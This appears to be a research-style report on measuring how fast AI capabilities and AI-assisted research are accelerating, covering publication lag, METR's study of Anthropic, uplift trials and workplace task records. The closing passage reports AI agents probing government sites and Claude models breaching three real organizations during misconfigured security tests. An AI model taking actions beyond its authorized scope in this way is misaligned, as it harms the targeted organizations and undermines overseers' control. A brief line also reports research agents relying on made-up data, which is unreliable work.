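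### The "Frontier Lag" audit

Most academic researchers get no early access, so they test models that have already been released. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in published papers are behind the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for work on language models published from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 met their criteria, which required a numerical result from testing a named model on an applied task. They focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They used a DeepSeek model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers.

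For each paper, the study measured the gap in ECI score between the most capable model tested and the best model available on the test date. The first version, from May 2026, reported a median gap of 10.85 points. The September revision reported 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the best model tested in the median paper was about ten months behind the frontier.

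That result depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text give a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The last column converts their medians to months at 12.5 points a year.

| Basis for the test date | Median gap | Equivalent progress |
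|---|---|---|
| Assume testing on the day of publication | 14.84 points | 14 months |
| Assume 180 days before publication | 10.45 points | 10 months |
| Assume 365 days before publication | 3.83 points | 4 months |
| Use only the 746 scored papers that state a date | 3.52 points | 3 months |

If the papers with stated dates are typical, the gap at the time of testing is about a third of the headline figure. They may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of coding papers did. The gap remained positive under every assumption, which is strong evidence that academic papers are behind, but its size is uncertain.

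The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). The first version's estimate was 5.53 points. At the revised rate, papers fall about four months further behind each year.

It is unclear how much of the delay comes from peer review. The first version estimated that peer review could account for about a quarter of the gap, but the revision concludes that the share can't be calculated from outside figures on publication delays. The table helps show why. The first row approximates the gap a reader faces on publication day. If tests took place 180 days before publication, about 30% of that gap built up between testing and publication. If they took place a year before, the share is about 74%. Both figures include the time spent writing as well as peer review.

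The rest of the gap comes from the choice of model. In papers from early 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, and 185 of the 3,868 papers from that year tested nothing better than GPT-3.5. Cost is a likely reason. According to the first version, a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a cheaper model from the same company.

Gringras and Salahshoor also looked for papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. The median difference was 12.63 points, but most of these cases compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed release dates were exactly 90 days apart. When they moved GPT-4's date by one day, the median fell to 8.54 points.

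Readers often can't correct for the gap themselves. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% state whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests on newer models, so they can't tell how many of the reported failures are out of date.

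## Detecting that AI progress has sped up

Delays in testing matter more when progress is faster, so testers need to know when the pace changes. They usually find out late because they need several models, spread over enough time to fit a trend line, to show that scores are rising faster. One unusually strong model can show only that the best score has jumped.

### Why a slope takes longer than a level

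Suppose each model has a release date *t* and a score on a capability index, and the scores scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of *σ*. The scatter comes partly from noisy tests and partly from real differences between models, such as size. The slope of the best-fitting line is the pace of progress, and its standard error is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where *t̄* is the average release date. A model released near the middle of the period adds almost nothing to the sum, and models at the two ends add the most.

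In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model every two months, and the models' scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 index points. On the day of one release, the pace of progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. The testers know the old pace exactly but allow for a jump in level as well. Six months later they have four models, at 0, 2, 4 and 6 months. The squared distances from the average date are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20 square months, or 0.139 square years. The standard error is 3/√0.139, about 8 points a year, so the rise of 14 points a year is only 1.7 standard errors, below the common minimum of two for calling a change real.

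| Months since the change | Models | Standard error, points a year | Rise from 14 to 28, in standard errors | Rise from 14 to 21, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

The doubling in pace takes eight months to pass two standard errors, and a 1.5-fold rise takes a year. But a sudden jump of 7 points, equal to half a year of progress at the old pace, is 2.3 standard errors on the first model that shows it.

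More frequent releases help less than waiting does. With a release every month, the doubling would reach 2.1 standard errors after six months, compared with 2.5 after eight months on the slower schedule. If the testers knew the date of the change and could rule out a jump, the new line would have to start where the old one ended, and the doubling would reach 2.9 standard errors after six months. But real testers have to choose the date after looking at the data, which makes chance patterns look like breaks. They also tend to check again after each release. Six independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Real checks share much of their data, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

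A rule that depends on the pace of progress exceeding a threshold is even harder to apply. Suppose the threshold is twice the old pace, and the developer's true pace is 2.2 times the old one. The testers would see within months that progress had sped up, but they would need about two years of releases before their estimate of the pace was two standard errors above the threshold.

A combined series can also speed up when none of its parts does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Similarly, the trend line through the industry's best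 scores can steepen because a developer that was already improving faster has taken the lead.

### The speed-up of 2024

The first hint of a speed-up came from Kwa and colleagues' time-horizon study and rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. On 16 April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader analysis of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

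Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. A curve with more parameters can always match past data more closely, but it does better in this test only if it also predicts later models better.

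On three of the measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so progress had jumped and sped up around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise new rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because within a few months developers had begun training models to reason at length, using more reinforcement learning, and using more computing power to run models.

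Counting only record-setting models can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with scores interpolated between releases, and their conclusions held.

WeirdML V2 showed no break, since a single line through all the data predicted best. Developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such a restricted setting, which could explain why progress sped up elsewhere but not there. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have trained hardest. The study is good evidence that progress sped up on such work, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

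Epoch AI's report came out about 16 months after OpenAI released o1, partly because of its method. A forecast can reflect the faster pace only after the data used to fit the curve includes several reasoning models, and the researchers then need another six months of releases to score it.

### What Anthropic's threshold requires

The study covered the whole industry, but Anthropic has a rule that depends on its own pace. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for automated research, popularly called "dramatic acceleration". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to reach it. A single model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, which the policy defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate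 within one year.

The second route has further conditions:

- The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A larger staff or more computing does not count.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

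The policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the training run that tests it. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI speeds up 20% of the work twelvefold (*f* = 20%, *s* = 12), the overall pace increases only 1.2-fold. To double the pace, AI would have to speed up about 55% of the work twelvefold.

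The words "or expect" matter because a rule based only on observation would take effect long after the change it was meant to catch. Nobody can literally observe two years' progress in one year until the year is over, and the invented case shows that even a year of releases is not enough to tell whether a pace near the threshold is above it.

### From Mythos Preview to the August risk report

Claude Mythos Preview gave the first strong sign of faster progress at Anthropic in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the model's large gain on Anthropic's index but also gives reasons for doubt. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic had simply used more computing than its trend would suggest, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also have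 optimized more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its index above Epoch AI's independent scores. Naam tried to check the size of the jump by using a Claude model to rescale the score.

One large gain is not enough to tell a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress. If a developer's index score starts rising by 28 points a year instead of 14, its newest model will be 7 points above the old trend after six months. A single jump of 7 points, followed by progress at the old pace, would give the same result on that date. Evaluators can tell the two apart only as more models arrive. A year after the change, the score would be 14 points above the old trend if the pace had doubled, but still only 7 points above it if there had been a single jump.

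Staff surveys offered faster feedback but were hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having each technical employee work four hours, without AI, for every hour they work now. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely. METR's review of the February risk report had already pointed out that respondents to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

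Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it considered its models a key factor in the faster trend continuing.

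METR later read the private version, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the leading indicators, which are meant to show a change before model scores do, implied an acceleration of 1.97.

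"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader could equally take it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's broader judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. This doesn't necessarily mean that the pace rose between the two cards, because each new model adds a point to the end of a short trend line and can change the estimate a lot.

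### METR's study

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not run the unreleased models themselves, so they relied on Anthropic's scores. Brinsa notes that the data included the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

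METR had reasons to be skeptical of a speed-up before it began. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a marked speed-up would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of computing. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to raise the overall pace.

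The study was published on 5 November. Its main estimate was that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The baseline period began in March 2024, so it already included the arrival of reasoning models. The new speed-up therefore came on top of at least part of the one Epoch AI had found.

The unreleased models that raised the estimate from the Haiku card's 1.7 also strengthened the evidence for a lasting change of pace. The blogger Zvi had doubted that progress made a single jump at Mythos and then continued at its old pace, but he accepted this as a valid reading of the public models. He thinks it no longer fits once the internal models are included. METR also found a lasting change more plausible after including them. Outsiders who had only public releases were therefore missing the most recent data points, which affect the slope most.

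METR tested how far the result depended on its choices:

| What the estimate covers | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Uncertainty in each model's score (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | around 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

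According to Brinsa, the 95% interval does not cover uncertainty about which models to include in the fit. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 could be due to Anthropic's earlier figures being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, because further automation could speed up research more, and because AECI growth had sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact. It could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons why Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow. Slow early progress lowers the baseline, which raises the ratio of recent progress to early progress. If the true baseline was 20%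 higher than measured, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, since every version of the analysis gave a factor above 1, but the evidence that the factor is close to 2 is much weaker. Most METR staff on the project accepted that figure, relying partly on evidence they could not publish.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

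There was no simple way to measure that share, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. According to Brinsa, one researcher credited AI with letting staff test many more ideas, including some they would once have skipped because the coding took too long. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarizes the case against such explanations, which is that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but none of them explains why it lasted.

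The polls at Anthropic again gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the twelvefold productivity gain in October was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The poll and the index can both be right, because if AI made about 52% of the relevant work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, overall progress would be 1.9 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the poll, in which employees voted with emoji reactions, was accurate.

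The 80% figure also affects how close Anthropic was to the threshold, because the policy requires a doubling relative to both past progress and the progress expected without significant AI contributions. Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the baseline, which is close to the first standard. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.18 times the baseline without that added help. Its actual pace would then be only about 1.6 times the pace without it, well short of the second standard. This estimate is rough because the baseline itself included some help from AI, which would raise the second ratio by an unknown amount.

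### Four views of the same threshold

Several well-informed people read this evidence differently, partly because of when Anthropic made its statements. The company was preparing at the time to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe the risks to its business, including the risk that its research might speed up unnoticed.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Last date covered by the August risk report |
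| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus warns that it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | An amendment adds that this has already happened in the past, and that Anthropic may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its study and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that Anthropic does not consider this model to have met the threshold, but is uncertain |
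| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold |

In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had been late to recognize a change in its own progress. Developers rarely make such admissions. Zinner, who compared the three filings, notes that the admission remains in the 10 November version. He found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

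METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it. METR therefore objected more to the public report's confidence than to its conclusion.

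Cotra made the stronger claim that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her case is straightforward if 1.9 counts as a doubling, since the interval extends to 2.8 and AI accounts for most of the speedup. It is weaker if the policy requires a doubling over what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. Her statement came out before the filing of 10 November, and Anthropic's determination brought their positions closer, but they still differed. Cotra was describing progress that had already happened, while Anthropic said it based its determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

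The determination is therefore compatible with the previous day's system card, which assessed one released model. It also makes the recognition lag ambiguous. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it acknowledged this at least 118 days late. If its observed pace was still below the threshold on 10 November, it acted early and the lag was negative. The public evidence is not enough to establish which is true.

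Zvi was surprised mainly that others were surprised. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the Opus 5.5 card had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. On this view, much of what seemed new in November had already been published but not taken seriously, and better measurement would not have prevented that delay.

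Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. That report should help most with the forecasts, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR also lists forecasts of future models' scores among the evidence it could not share because of redactions.

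The redactions also affect the rest of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can check the reasoning behind the 1.9, but not METR's finding that nothing seemed likely to slow progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

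### Does "twice as fast" mean anything on an index?

Even when an estimate has no redactions, a comparison of two rates of increase in an index may depend on how its designers spaced the scale, because an index has no natural unit.

Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130 on one index. Progress on that index was twice as fast in the second year as in the first. A second index might rank the models in the same order but score them 100, 115 and 130, which shows no acceleration. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio between the two years' gains, but stretching one part of the scale more than another does.

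The statistical model behind an index supplies a unit of a kind. In the one that Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of a correct answer are e^(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), so each additional point of ability multiplies the odds on a given question by the same factor. But the designers still have to place hard questions relative to easy ones, and few models have results on both. This becomes more important as benchmarks saturate, because the newest models get their scores mostly from the hardest questions. Bot Mutiny notes that METR listed the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks as a limitation.

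METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and it found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore support some acceleration, but they aren't enough to determine whether it was slight or almost threefold without an assumption about the difficulty scale.

Anthropic's policy measures progress in baseline years rather than index points, which makes the threshold easier to understand. But to say that a model is two years ahead of last year's, Anthropic still has to estimate where the old trend would have been after two years, at a level that no model had reached at the old pace. That estimate depends on the index, because a trend that is a straight line on one index is a curve on another.

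Naam's main objection, that benchmark gains may not translate into equal gains in research, would remain even if everyone agreed on a scale. OpenAI's data on real research tasks give it some support. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for a similar reason. If models improve twice as fast at work with checkable answers but no faster at choosing which experiments are worth running, the index will show a doubling while research speeds up by less.

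Developers could reduce some of these problems by publishing a measure from an earlier stage of training. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity in pretraining in November 2026, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed it as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so it does not depend on a bank of questions that models outgrow. Developers can also measure it throughout a training run. If such a measure had a scatter equal to 1 index point instead of 3, testers in the invented case would see the doubling at 3.3 standard errors after four months. But the measure would cover only pretraining, so they would miss any speed-up from reinforcement learning or better tools.

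## What real use reveals, and when

Benchmarks and indexes show what a model can do on prepared tasks. Three other kinds of evidence show what happens when people use a model. Controlled trials measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Workplace records show how often agents finish the jobs employees give them, including vague or tedious ones that test builders leave out. Incidents show what models did in situations nobody had planned to test.

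A trial can take most of a year from its first session to publication, but a company can summarize its own records within weeks. Incidents in 2026 took from a few days to about four months to become public.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

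The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a large effect. The AI group would have needed about 13 completions, or 17%, to differ significantly from the internet group's five at the usual 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement on a base rate of 6.6% would require roughly 1,300 people in each group, or about 400,000 hours of laboratory time at 156 hours per person.

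In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. The AI group did get further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of the AI group than of the others reached that step. In growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others.

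Laboratory use revealed limits in the models' help that a benchmark could not have shown. Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but in the laboratory they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the central tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### What the trial can say about newer models

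The paper came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session and nearly eight months after the first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to models that developers had replaced by then, and does not limit what later models can add. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Some of these obstacles may be smaller now. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one cause of failure. Better answers may help less with manual skill or with keeping cells uncontaminated, although a model that interprets participants' photographs more accurately might help there too. The trial can't show how much each cause contributed to the failure, so nobody can calculate a newer model's effect by adjusting the old result for the newer model's better benchmark scores.

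A test with a robot dog shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 466* that Anthropic found in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do a set of robot-programming tasks by itself. People working with the model were about twice as effective as people without it, and needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes. Anyone still citing the first result would have described AI as a useful assistant for work it could by then mostly do alone. Programming a robot is closer than laboratory work to what developers train models for, so the same change may not have happened in biology.

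The biology trial is still useful as a baseline. Researchers could repeat it with the same tasks and a 2026 model to measure how much more the newer model helps. The repeat would take another eight months unless they shortened the analysis or published the main outcome first.

### A trial that AI made harder to run

METR has run a similar trial twice with experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first round, in early 2025, AI made the work slower. METR started a second round with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

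| Group | When | Time taken with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it.

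Leaving out a few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks in the trial, but developers hold back one task in ten, and AI would save 90% of the time on those. The average saving per task, including the ones held back, is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90%, or almost 13%, about three times what the trial measures. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern in METR's data. The speedup was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

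The developers' way of working caused other measurement problems. Some ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Others produced work of different quality with AI, so the same time spent did not always produce equally good work.

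These problems grow as AI gets better, because people who benefit more from it are less willing to give it up. The trial's error is therefore likely to be largest just when AI has become much more useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes recent models as causing "material acceleration". Both new intervals include no effect, so that conclusion relies on conversations with developers as well as the trial.

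METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments would keep more people in the trial but cover less of their normal work. Setting the tasks in advance would stop developers from holding any back, but they would no longer choose their own tasks. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, but even fewer enthusiasts would then agree to take part.

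### How OpenAI counts completed research tasks

Workplace records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up the tool. They can also be available quickly. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 came out on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). In those figures, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help had risen from 23% to 46% since March, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% to 35%.

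The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. Under the method OpenAI explained in its September update, an AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded at the task a researcher gave it, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* says OpenAI changed the method for November, so the details may differ.

Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the measured success rate. If the classifier could not judge 30% of the tasks and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true rate across all tasks could be from 32% to 62%. Some apparent successes may also be wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that people may need to substantially correct work that looks finished.

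OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers ask agents to do. Its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers assigned only these two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no change in ability. But OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

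Records of output are even harder to turn into a measure of ability. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be. If agents write longer code for the same job, part of the eightfold increase doesn't reflect more work done. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

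### Do benchmarks announce milestones too early?

Naam thinks these records show that benchmarks greatly overstate real ability. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. If the workplace horizon doubled every four months, growing 33-fold would take about 20 months, so agents would reach each milestone at work that long after benchmark scores suggested they had.

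OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The table applies the time horizon's logistic formula to the two task ranges, using midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon agrees with Naam's figure and barely grew, which supports his claim that real progress at this level of reliability has been slow. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's benchmark. The calculation uses only two data points per month, and the 80% horizons require extrapolating to much shorter tasks, but it suggests that agents' ability to do longer tasks improved much faster than their reliability on short ones. Whether a milestone was declared too early on the basis of a benchmark then depends on whether it requires agents to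 do the work reliably or only some of the time.

The two kinds of measurement may also be based on people with different levels of experience. METR's task lengths are the times that capable newcomers need, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, this difference could reduce a 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold, or seven months of progress. If they refer to newcomers, no such correction applies.

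The rest of the gap may come from the kind of work done in real workplaces where, as Lee points out, goals can change partway through a task and people may disagree about whether somebody did it well. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt to test this kind of work. Researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days. The original authors rejected both resulting papers.

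The agents had suggested directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them because of poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures came from poor judgment over several days, which a benchmark of short, checkable tasks would not show.

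OpenAI's announcement of an "automated research intern" in September 2026 shows how a milestone's wording can make it seem to arrive early. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months its data covered, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The claim can be true because the definition allows for human direction, but a reader who took it to mean several days of unaided work would date that ability too early.

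### Workplace data lag too

A common reply to Naam is that workplace data also lag, because people need time to learn what a new tool can do. Habits were changing fast at OpenAI, where company records put the rise in agents' working time per researcher at elevenfold between May and October. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. OpenAI also released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in that time, so the growth probably came partly from better agents and partly from researchers finding more uses for them.

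This learning affects how much people use agents more directly than it affects how often the agents succeed. If a researcher never thinks of giving a task to an agent, the task doesn't appear in the records and the success rate stays the same. Learning can still raise the success rate if people get better at explaining tasks or choosing suitable ones.

The delay is probably too short to explain all of Naam's 33-fold gap. If researchers take three months to learn to use a model well, and horizons double every four months, the records understate ability by a factor of about 1.7. Explaining the whole gap would take a delay of 20 months, longer than the current models have existed. But a three-month delay combined with a tenfold difference between experts and newcomers would leave only about a twofold gap unexplained. Neither the delay nor the tenfold difference is well established, but the real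 disagreement between the records and the benchmarks may be much smaller than 33-fold.

The biology trial offers a little evidence against fast learning. Participants got four hours of training with the models and then used them for eight weeks. Over that time, they came to think the models helped them less, while people in the internet group came to think AI would have helped them more. People who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. But AI researchers may learn to use coding agents differently from how beginners in a laboratory learn to use models.

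Developers could measure the delay directly by keeping one unchanged model in use for several months after release. If its success rate on similar tasks kept rising, the improvement would have to come from the users or from the tools around the model. Companies that replace their models every few months rarely have this data, and researchers would have to keep using an older model to collect it.

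### How long incidents stayed hidden

Incidents can reveal an ability without anyone designing a test, but only after someone notices them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents probed US government sites, including a Medicare portal. Anthropic's models breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The July attack on Hugging Face, also listed in the table, came to light unusually quickly.

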